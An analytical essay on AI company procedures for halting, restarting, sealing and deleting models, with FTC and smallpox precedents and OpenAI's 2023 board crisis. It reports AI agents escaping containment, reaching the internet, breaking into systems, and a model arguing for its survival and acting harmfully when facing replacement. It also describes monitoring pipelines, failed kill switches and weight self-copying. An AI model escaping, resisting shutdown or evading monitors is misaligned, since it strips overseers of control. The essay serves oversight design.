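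This was only a partial halt, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and the Astra work that already met the new rules. A strict reader of the policy could object that "halt further development" means stopping all of it. OpenAI could reply that its evidence about Astra was preliminary and that it needed smaller runs to test its safeguards. The reply is reasonable, because a company that stops every experiment may never learn enough to restart safely. But if the company decides how much development a halt must stop, outsiders can't predict what it will do next time.

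The written condition for ending the halt is also weak. Read literally, it requires OpenAI only to have specified adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. In August the company went further and made jobs wait until they met the new requirements, and the policy should make that the condition for ending a halt.

OpenAI's new monitoring procedure is more precise about when to stop:

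1. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring picks up the activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams.
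5. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets these deadlines, a dangerous job could run for about an hour after the monitoring detects it. The rule's main strength is that staff don't have to prove the danger is real, so an unresolved argument ends in a pause. Its main weakness is that a person still has to pause the job, perhaps in the middle of the night and against the wishes of colleagues whose work it will interrupt.

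The monitoring covers reinforcement learning training and tests in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use with tools. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) draws attention to the computing this requires. OpenAI's figure is about 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total computing. The August pause and the 11-day pause that followed in September together lasted about 7 percent of a year, so for work affected by both pauses and the monitoring, constant monitoring may use up more computing than the pauses did.

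### September: quick to notice, slow to stop

On September 20, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot instead. The response went as follows:

- Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes.
- Human reviewers acknowledged it three minutes later.
- An automatic shutdown failed.
- Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

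*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) gives the first two times, and *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) also reports the failed "kill switch". OpenAI thus took at most about 18 minutes to get the alert to a person and several times as long to stop the model. If this alert belonged to the most serious class, the 30-minute rule required a pause roughly two hours earlier. The incident did little harm compared with July, but the same delay could be disastrous if a model were copying its own weights.

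According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company's safety case (its structured argument that the run was safe) had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring noticed. Neither assumption concerned whether the shutdown would work, which turned out to matter just as much. A safety case for a training run should therefore include evidence from recent drills showing that staff can stop the run and how long that takes.

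Writing the assumptions down still helped. OpenAI didn't have to debate how dangerous the agent's conversation with a chatbot had been, because one of the stated reasons for considering the run safe no longer held. A failed assumption is a much clearer trigger for a halt than a general feeling that something is wrong, and it works equally well whether people are calm or frightened.

OpenAI stopped the affected run first. It later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and announced this decision on September 25. Any other run that relied on the same restrictions was exposed until OpenAI fixed them or paused the run. A company that finds a fault in a shared safeguard should normally pause everything that relies on it immediately, then exempt whatever it can show is unaffected.

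Bad publicity may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to widen the halt. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed other incidents in which its agents acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. However, OpenAI's stated conditions for restarting concerned the network gap. It had to verify the repair and have people attack the system again to look for other weaknesses.

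OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident, in environments without internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause was easy to reverse for most projects, but the company did not restart the run that caused it, even though the training had already penalised this kind of escape. It planned a new run instead, with additional measures to keep the model on its assigned task.

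### Written dissent, vetoes and a faster switch

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run should start or continue. The staff responsible write a safety case that covers how they are training the model to behave, isolating it and monitoring it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

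华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) describes a demanding approval process for OpenAI's training runs. A different team member writes a dissent that sets out any flaws in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI makes this part of performance reviews.

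The written dissent may be the most useful part. One person has the job of disagreeing, so nobody has to volunteer for an unpopular role, and there is a record of whether the team answered or ignored a particular warning. The dissent's quality will depend on who writes it, since a junior colleague of the people whose training run is under review may raise only minor concerns.

Any reviewer can veto a restart, so the decision depends on the most worried one. But the reviewers are not fully independent, because they all work for the same company and some are responsible for the progress of its research. The guidelines also give internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, access to the documents, and give auditors enough access to check the claims. Giving the safety committee its own veto would add a reviewer with less to gain from restarting.

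The guidelines require an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This wouldn't have helped on September 20, because somebody acknowledged the alert in three minutes. Someone can acknowledge an alert without deciding what to do about it. The 30-minute rule is better designed because its deadline applies to resolving the alert. OpenAI could combine the two rules by automatically pausing a run unless, within 30 minutes, a named person records why the alert is false.

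The guidelines also cover problems found without an alert. If someone finds a new security flaw that might invalidate a safety case, OpenAI should immediately start its plan for pausing every run that depends on that case. That would address the September problem of a shared safeguard faster than deciding on each run separately.

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI has connected it to every job in its research infrastructure that runs a model, including training, testing and data processing, and built it to keep working when other systems fail. The models also stop if Control Room itself goes down. A breakdown could therefore interrupt a lot of harmless research, but this is the right way for the system to fail because the research can resume.

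The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so the system speeds up only the last part of the response. On September 20, it would have shortened the time spent trying to stop the run but not any time staff spent deliberating. An automatic shutdown has already failed once, so OpenAI also needs to regularly test its automatic stop for models that reach the internet. The tests should be on live jobs, and some should be outside normal working hours.

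### Easy to stop, hard to restart

By November, OpenAI's rules had made it much easier to stop a run than to restart one. The people on call can stop a run without a vote or a waiting period, and in some cases software can stop it automatically. Restarting after a serious problem requires evidence, a written dissent and the agreement of several senior people. The company's five restarts in 2026 give some idea of which requirements matter.

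| What OpenAI had stopped | What it did before restarting | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-running model | Built new tests and a monitor, then replayed earlier failures | No serious circumvention in the first several weeks |
| Security tests in early July | Repaired the service and closed known gaps | Agents regained internet access the same day |
| Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, from July 19 | Reviewed each job under stricter isolation | Some resumed, and others stayed paused for weeks |
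| Training of the latest models, for two weeks | Attacked its own systems to find weaknesses and extended monitoring | An agent in training reached the internet on September 20 |
| Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models, until October 1 | Verified the repair, tested further and removed internet access | Training continued offline |

The early July restart went wrong because OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about without understanding what the agents were doing. The August work was much more thorough but still missed a gap, though better monitoring let OpenAI notice the next escape in minutes instead of weeks. This suggests that even thorough checks before a restart can't replace the ability to stop again quickly. The evidence is limited, since it covers only five cases at one company and comes mainly from the company itself.

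Strict restart rules can also make people less willing to stop. An engineer who knows that a halt will lead to weeks of paperwork and three possible vetoes may wait for more evidence, or persuade themselves that the alert is false. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its old policy. To avoid this, the team on call should be able to restart the job within an hour if it can show that the alert was false. The full review should apply only when the problem was real or nobody can explain the alert.

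OpenAI said in August that it was writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The rules should give those two powers to different people. The team whose project is delayed can help explain an incident, but it shouldn't decide when the incident is over.

### Anthropic's case for not pausing

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause alone, mainly because it thought competitors with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

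The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A halt is a response to safeguards that have failed or may soon fail, so a company whose safeguards work gains little from copying a competitor's halt. Halting anyway might look responsible while delaying useful research, including safety research.

It is hard to know whether the safeguards work. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment before the agents escaped from it in July, so it might have made the same statement in June. Anthropic also had problems that summer. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had left the test environment and reached real systems. Two affected companies learned of this only when Anthropic told them.

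Anthropic could fairly reply that the cause was a mistake in how an outside partner's test network was set up, not a failure of its training guardrails. But a company with excellent guardrails can still suffer an escape from anywhere it doesn't apply them, and OpenAI's July incident also began in a test environment with weaker protection than its public products had.

Anthropic also acted more like OpenAI than its statement suggested. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. In November it announced a six-week delay to its newest model. OpenAI, which still had a written commitment to halt, had kept part of its work going. In 2026, the written promises were therefore a poor guide to how much work each company would stop.

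OpenAI has come to share some of Anthropic's worry about competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, but it has not settled where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it. Shared rules would help most with long halts. Nobody knows how far OpenAI fell behind in 2026, but pauses of two weeks and 11 days are too short to be a good test of whether a careful company would fall permanently behind.

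The competitive argument is therefore a reason to keep halts short and well prepared and to negotiate about long ones, but a weak reason to delay a stop during an incident. Stopping for a few hours is unlikely to change a company's competitive position.

### When customers depend on the service

ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running during the September pause, and the July incident didn't interrupt the company's products either. OpenAI's record therefore provides little evidence about withdrawing a model from the public, which could do much more immediate harm. A researcher who loses two weeks can usually continue where they left off, but a clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages would immediately need another way to sort them.

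In the earlier invented example, a hold that caused a loss of 2 per day was worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger was above 10 percent. If withdrawing the public service causes a loss of 8 per day, the threshold for withdrawing it rises to 40 percent. An alarm with a 30 percent chance of being real would therefore justify halting research but not withdrawing the service.

Public use may also increase the danger, because many more people can exploit it or suffer from it. If the daily harm from a real danger rises from 20 to 50, the threshold for halting the service falls back to 16 percent and the full halt is worthwhile again. Having many customers is therefore a reason to decide more carefully, but not always a reason to keep the model running. When the danger comes from one ability, a milder restriction may avoid most of the loss.

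Some safety work also depends on the models. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and its monitoring already relies on automated investigators. A company that switched off all its models might also switch off the systems that detect intruders. Customers who use a model to defend their networks would lose that defense too. Before an incident, the company should decide which defensive uses may continue during a halt, and keep an older or separate model ready in case the suspect model is the one used for defense.

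Customers can also prepare for a model's withdrawal, but only if they know what to expect. A developer could tell them what would lead it to withdraw a model, how much notice it would try to give, and whether an older version would remain available. It should avoid promising that it will always give notice, because in an emergency it would have to break that promise or leave a dangerous model running.

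The losses also grow the longer a halt lasts. Most businesses can cope without the model for an hour and many for a day, but after a few weeks they will have moved to a competitor. If that competitor has weaker safeguards, they may be no safer than they were with the suspect model.

### Whether a long halt needs a confirming vote

Requiring a vote before the initial halt would add delay when delay does the most harm. A vote some days later is easier to justify, because the emergency has passed and the halt has begun to cause losses for people who had no say in it.

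The right time to review a halt depends on how fast its losses rise. Suppose that a halt causes a loss of 2 units on the first day and that the daily loss grows by 1 each day. The suspected danger has a 30 percent chance of being real and would do 20 units of harm per day if it were, so the halt prevents an expected 6 units of harm per day. The halt's daily loss reaches 6 on the fifth day and exceeds the expected harm prevented after that, unless the investigation has changed the estimate of the danger. Somebody should review this halt by the fifth day. Research halts could be reviewed later because their losses grow more slowly.

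A vote adds little when the condition for ending a halt is easy to check. In September, OpenAI had to verify a repair and test the system again, and a vote by directors in the meantime could hardly have improved on that. The condition OpenAI set in August was vaguer. It said it would keep its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. People can claim that such a condition has been met, or never will be, depending on whether they want to proceed. A vote would at least make named people explain their answer.

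Frequent votes also have a drawback, because commercial pressure could end a justified halt at any one of them. A halt with a one-in-five chance of being overturned at each monthly vote would have only about a 26 percent chance of surviving six votes. A company can reduce this risk by voting when new evidence arrives, or by a set date if none does, instead of reopening the same argument every month.

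A research halt should continue until a majority votes to lift it, so that an executive who wants to restart can't end it by keeping the vote off the agenda. If the halt affects a public service that people depend on for their safety and the vote is missed, the decision should go immediately to a named outsider or a standby committee, because continuing the halt by default could also lead to deaths.

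The voters should include people who neither ordered the halt nor run the halted project. At OpenAI, the obvious choice is the board's safety committee, which already oversees such decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay includes a January review, but the chief executive who announced the delay would also judge whether it had achieved enough, while a new model was waiting to be released.

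## Deleting a model

A company can restart a halted model but not a deleted one. People often say a company has "killed" a model when it has done something much milder, so it helps to distinguish four acts.

| Act | What is left | How the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model from users | Weights that are ready to run | Switch the service back on |
| Ending its training | Weights and earlier checkpoints | Resume from the last checkpoint |
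| Sealing its weights | Encrypted copies that nobody can open alone | The people who hold the keys agree to open them |
| Destroying every copy | Logs, code and training data, at most | Train a similar model at roughly the original cost |

OpenAI's GPT-4o went through the mildest of these more than once. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that by then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on any given day. OpenAI let business and education customers use it in their customised chatbots until April 3, and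 at first changed nothing for developers who used the model through its programming interface.

Each of these steps changed only who could use GPT-4o. If OpenAI had erased the weights in August 2025, it could not have restored the model the next day.

### Why copies survive

To destroy a model, a company has to find every copy. Each group of servers that runs the model for users needs its own copy. Engineers save checkpoints and make variants for particular tasks, backup software copies files automatically, and researchers may keep a version in their own folders. A cloud partner may also have copies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, also ran on Microsoft's Azure service, where a worried customer asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026) whether the retirements applied there too. Both companies would probably have to act to destroy such a model.

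A developer cannot effectively delete a model once it has published the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying an open-weight model, saying that "once weights are released, they can't be recalled", according to Analytics Insight.

Other models may have learned from the deleted one. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers, and the new model acquires some of the same abilities and perhaps some of the same faults. The company then has to test those models and decide whether they are dangerous too.

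Encryption makes the search for copies much less important. If the company has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, nobody can read any copy without the key, a number short enough to write on a card. Destroying the key therefore makes all the copies useless at once, including forgotten backups. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure, and it is why cloud services give customers a recovery period before destroying a key.

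Destroying the encryption key works only if the company encrypted the weights before the copies spread. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who copied them from the server's memory doesn't need the key. The key may also have backups.

Even a careful company can show only that it destroyed the copies of the model it had listed, not that its list was complete.

### What OpenAI did with its misbehaving model

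OpenAI had trouble with its own list in July 2026. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that only a small number of staff used. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the company sealed it:

- By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models and locked down the weights.
- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.
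- On July 29, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use.

OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting the checkpoints so that the old keys would no longer work. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) had said publicly that the prototype was "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. It shut down the stray checkpoint the next day.

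If OpenAI had tried to delete the whole model family, it might have declared the deletion complete on July 23 and left a working version behind. Sealing the weights first gives staff time to look for anything they missed before anyone certifies that the model is gone.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the break-in, but a version of it was already on sale to the public. The July tests had lacked ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that including them could reduce the tendency to attack computer systems outside the assigned task by a factor of more than 100. Because the danger depended so much on the set-up, deleting GPT-5.6 Sol would have been an odd response.

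### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

American regulators have made companies destroy models because the companies misused personal data, not because the models might escape. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the photo app Everalbum of misusing its customers' pictures. A company can keep profiting from improperly collected data after deleting it if it keeps a model trained on that data, so the FTC wanted the models deleted too. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the earlier case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users.

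The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines for Everalbum:

| Deadline | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|
| 30 days after the order | Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts |
| 90 days after the order | Numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, and all models developed with users' biometric data |

The company could keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. It had to confirm the deletion within 30 days after that duty ended.

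These deadlines are maximums, so Everalbum could have deleted its models on the first day. The waiting period came earlier, when the FTC had provisionally accepted the settlement and had to publish it for 30 days of public comment. The FTC could then withdraw its acceptance or make the order final. It therefore decided twice, with a fixed period in between during which comments could bring new information.

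Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and the FTC could demand records and interview staff. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had destroyed the models. By January 2024 the FTC had used the remedy in three more settlements, the latest with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Whoever swears such a statement has a strong personal reason to look for forgotten copies, though they could still miss one.

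### Why keep a dangerous or unwanted model

A retired model may be evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Saved conversations can show what the model told a particular person, but an expert needs the weights to find out whether it tended to answer other people that way, or whether a different instruction would have prevented those answers. The weights are also needed to investigate a model that attacks its developer's systems, because its logs record what it did but can't fully show what it would do under other conditions.

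Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025) gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Users lose models they value, researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones, and models may resist being replaced. The fourth and most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models and, "moving forward", all models in significant internal use. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does. This leaves some important gaps:

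- It doesn't clearly cover a model that misbehaves during training or testing, before many staff use it. OpenAI's research prototype might not have qualified.
- It guarantees storage, not access.
- A buyer of the company's assets might not consider itself bound by the promise.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then produced a standard process and a trial support page.

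Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on January 5, 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published that February, reports that the company kept the model available to all paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays. It made no such promise for other models, because its costs rise with each model it serves.

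Storage alone is very cheap. In *Model weight preservation*, the philosopher Bradford Saad asked three AI models what it would cost to store one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each estimated less than $100 a year. These are rough guesses, but they would have to be too low by a factor of thousands before storage costs became a serious reason to delete a model.

The argument about resistance is based on laboratory tests. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and it took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. A model may have less reason to resist if it expects to be stored rather than erased.

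After OpenAI stopped running its research prototype, some people warned that future models would learn to resist harder, since even modest misbehavior might bring the most severe penalty. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that companies retire almost every model soon anyway. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models have stayed in service for a median of about a year and a half, and research checkpoints are usually retired much sooner. A misbehaving model therefore loses little by being withdrawn early, provided that the company keeps its weights, as OpenAI did. Routinely deleting weights would undermine this argument.

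### Häggström's objection

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström thinks the argument about resistance is misguided, because a company that has to choose its policies to avoid provoking a dangerous model should never have developed and deployed it. This is a good rule for deciding what to build, but it is less helpful to a company that discovers the problem after release.

His main objection is about safety:

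1. Companies test models before release, but the tests can miss dangerous abilities, and a capable model might deliberately hide them.
2. Users have often discovered new abilities in models months after release. A widely used model could therefore turn out to be extremely good at something like designing biological weapons.
3. The company would need to shut that model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them out.
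4. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights would be reckless, and Anthropic should break its promise.
5. Since this situation is plausible, Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise.

Escape may also be getting easier. Anthropic reports experiments suggesting that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as Android televisions and smart ovens, where a company would struggle to find every copy.

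A reader of Häggström's article proposed keeping the weights offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study the model until a set date for permanent deletion. This answers much of step 3, because the model would have no network to send itself over and an outside thief would have to enter the building. But an insider could still carry out a disk, and researchers would have to run the model to learn much from it.

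The last step of Häggström's argument is harder to answer. Even if offline storage is usually the right choice, managers who have publicly promised to keep every model may keep one they ought to destroy. Anthropic could solve this by adding an exception for severe danger. Saad finds the worry fairly compelling and thinks a promise with safety exceptions would be more credible than an absolute one. A capable model would probably expect the company to break an absolute promise in a catastrophe.

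How long a company should keep a dangerous model depends on how well it can protect it. Suppose the model's theft would cause a loss of 5,000 on the earlier invented scale, and thieves have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each year. Storing the model then adds an expected loss of 5 a year. If studying it is worth 20 in the first year and that value halves each year, the company should keep it for two years. Keeping it for a third year would bring no net gain or loss, since the research would be worth 5, and the company should delete it before the fourth. If the chance of theft were one in a hundred, the expected loss would be 50 a year, and the company should copy the logs and delete the model as soon as it was sure the model was dangerous.

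The harm from a theft may also shrink. OpenAI expects many outside models, including some with public weights, to soon match the abilities of its July models. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, they gain little by stealing the sealed one. Deletion therefore protects people most in the early months, when investigators also most need the model.

### Saad's doubts about preservation

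Saad welcomes Anthropic's promise mainly as a precedent, because it encourages companies to avoid irreversible acts and to take the possible interests of AI systems seriously. He is much less sure that it would directly help those systems. Suppose that some of them are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Whether storing the weights keeps such a being alive depends on what the being is:

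- If it is the model as a purely mathematical object, like a number, nobody can destroy it and it needs no protection.
- If it is a particular piece of hardware running the model, a file stored elsewhere won't save it. The same AI-generated estimates put the price of preserving all the hardware at a million to a hundred million times that of storing one copy.
- If it is a single conversation, which may pass between several machines, it is doubtful that a stored copy of the weights would preserve it.

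Saad compares stored weights to stored DNA. If somebody kept your DNA and later used it to create another person, you wouldn't have survived. Unlike DNA, which doesn't hold a person's psychology, weights hold most of a model's. Saad replies that even a perfect psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't keep you alive.

The argument about resistance has the same weakness, since a stored file would do little to reassure a model that reasoned like Saad. Saad suggests asking models about this in their retirement interviews, after explaining the competing views. When he tried it, versions of Claude said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers can depend heavily on how the interviewer phrases the question.

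These doubts don't affect the value of the weights to investigators and researchers. If a model isn't dangerous and nobody knows what would count as harming it, spending $100 a year to keep the question open seems sensible.

### The smallpox stocks

There is a precedent for storing something securely and setting a later date to destroy it. After vaccination eliminated smallpox, two laboratories, in Koltsovo, Russia, and Atlanta in the United States, kept stocks of the variola virus that causes it. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), resolved in 1996 and 1999 that the stocks should be destroyed. In 2011 it reaffirmed this but left the date to a future consensus, once research crucial to public health was complete. According to WHO's 2025 progress report, which recommends more research, both collections still exist.

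The delay has produced useful knowledge. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018. Most of WHO's expert advisers thought the live virus was still needed to develop further drugs, but most thought it was no longer needed to develop safer vaccines beyond those already under study. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. By 2024, WHO's member states were also citing the research's benefits in outbreaks of mpox, a related disease.

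Meanwhile, the case for destruction changed when scientists built the related horsepox virus from scratch, which suggested that somebody could recreate smallpox too. Destroying the two collections would still prevent a leak or theft from them, but it could no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. In 2014, staff at another American facility also found 16 old vials outside the official stocks that were labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it, and six held live virus.

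Keeping the stocks may well have been right, but the procedure favors keeping them. The laboratories keep the virus whenever countries fail to agree, so those who want to keep it only have to prevent a consensus. Each finished research project can also lead to another. A company that seals a model "until the research is complete" would probably keep it indefinitely for the same reasons. When it seals the model, it should list the experiments, set a date for a decision, and require a vote to keep the model as well as a vote to destroy it.

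WHO also offers a good example of how to carry out the destruction. After laboratory analysis of the forgotten vials, staff destroyed them in front of WHO biosafety personnel, a member of the expert committee and other witnesses.

### A deletion procedure, step by step

Suppose again that a monitor reports a model for planting security holes in its developer's code. The company has a board of seven and could proceed like this:

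| Time | Step | Who decides | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Withdraw the model and stop its jobs | Any engineer on duty | Yes, within hours |
| Days 1–14 | Find all copies, seal two of them offline and erase the rest | The head of security and an outside custodian | Yes, from the sealed copies |
| Days 1–14 | Copy the logs, test results and training records to separate storage | The investigator | Nothing to undo |
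| Day 15 | Vote on whether the evidence justifies deletion | The board | Yes, with another vote |
| Day 105 | Vote on a written deletion plan | At least five of the seven directors | Yes, until someone destroys the keys |
| Day 106 | Destroy the keys in front of witnesses | The custodians, under the board's order | No |

Before erasing the other copies, staff should check that both sealed copies open and run. They should also preserve the software needed to run the model, since an investigator cannot use the weights without it.

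The 90 days between the votes could be split into 30 for the company's own tests, 45 for an outside evaluator to repeat and extend them, and 15 for the directors to read the results. If the model is dangerous and the offline store is as good as in the earlier example, 90 days of storage adds an expected loss of about 1.2. A wrongful deletion causes a loss of 100, so the interval is worthwhile if it has even a 2 percent chance of preventing one.

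The company splits the key to the sealed copies into five shares, one for each custodian. Any three shares can rebuild the key, while two reveal nothing about it. This also determines how many custodians it takes to destroy the model, because losing three shares leaves only two:

| Shares needed to open the model | Lost shares that make it unreadable forever |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 |
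| 4 of 5 | 2 |

Making a model harder to open therefore makes it easier to destroy, whether by accident or on purpose. Requiring three shares is a reasonable compromise. If at most two custodians work for the company, its chief executive can't open or destroy the model by pressuring staff. The custodians should combine their shares only inside a secure device that never displays the full key. Otherwise somebody could write the key down during a research session and use it to recover the model after deletion.

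At the second vote, the directors should know which of the listed experiments are unfinished, whether any court needs the weights as evidence, and whether models with similar abilities are already public. They should also decide what to do about the model's descendants. If fewer than five directors support deletion, a simple majority can keep the model sealed for up to a year, but only for experiments it names. If neither proposal passes, or the board fails to meet, the outside evaluator has 30 days to choose between them while the model stays sealed, so that neither side can win by staying away.

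To delete a model, all five custodians destroy their shares and any backups in front of outside witnesses. Staff confirm that the sealed copies no longer open, then erase them in case a key has survived. The head of security signs a statement listing every copy the company found. If another turns up later, the company has to report it and reopen the investigation.

### When an emergency should shorten the procedure

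The procedure should be faster if someone is stealing the weights and engineers can't cut the connection. Any authorised engineer should be able to erase the exposed copy at once, as long as an offline copy exists. The company loses some time and perhaps some recent training, but it can still recover the model. The company should therefore routinely make offline copies of its most capable models.

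Destroying the last copy on the same day is much harder to justify. It makes sense only if the danger would be catastrophic, the offline store is about to fail, and destroying the keys would keep the model out of the wrong hands. An armed seizure of the building or evidence that several custodians were conspiring to steal the model might qualify. Even then, the custodians should first try to move the copy. If they can't, the board could vote once instead of twice, but an outside person who has seen the evidence should also have to agree.

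A frightening test result isn't enough to justify deleting a model, because a working seal already contains that danger. Neither is a successful theft, because defenders could use the company's own copy to learn how to stop the stolen one.

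## Removing a leader

Unlike a sealed model, a chief executive who hears of a coming dismissal can recruit allies. For that reason, OpenAI's directors kept their plan to dismiss Sam Altman secret from him in November 2023, but he was back within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair. The other four removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier in 2023 and had not been replaced. On a board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

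The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning.

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He discussed them with the three independent directors, who asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. He described this under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

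The following times are Pacific, and some of them come from an account that Brockman posted online that Friday.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16, evening | Murati learns of the plan |
| Friday, about noon | The four directors dismiss Altman on a video call, with only minutes' warning |
| Friday, 12:23 p.m. | Sutskever calls Brockman, who loses his board seat but may keep his job |
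| Friday, about 12:30 p.m. | The board announces the dismissal and names Murati interim chief executive |
| Friday evening | Brockman and three senior researchers resign |
| Saturday | The board agrees in principle to resign and take Altman back, then misses the deadline |
| Sunday | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's offices, but the board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch |
| Monday | Microsoft hires Altman and Brockman, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns |
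| Tuesday, late evening | The two sides agree that Altman will return under a new board |

Sutskever himself signed the employees' letter. He testified at the trial in May 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

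### What the investigation found

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The lawyers found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. They also concluded that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company, and that the board had the power to dismiss Altman but his conduct had not required it (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

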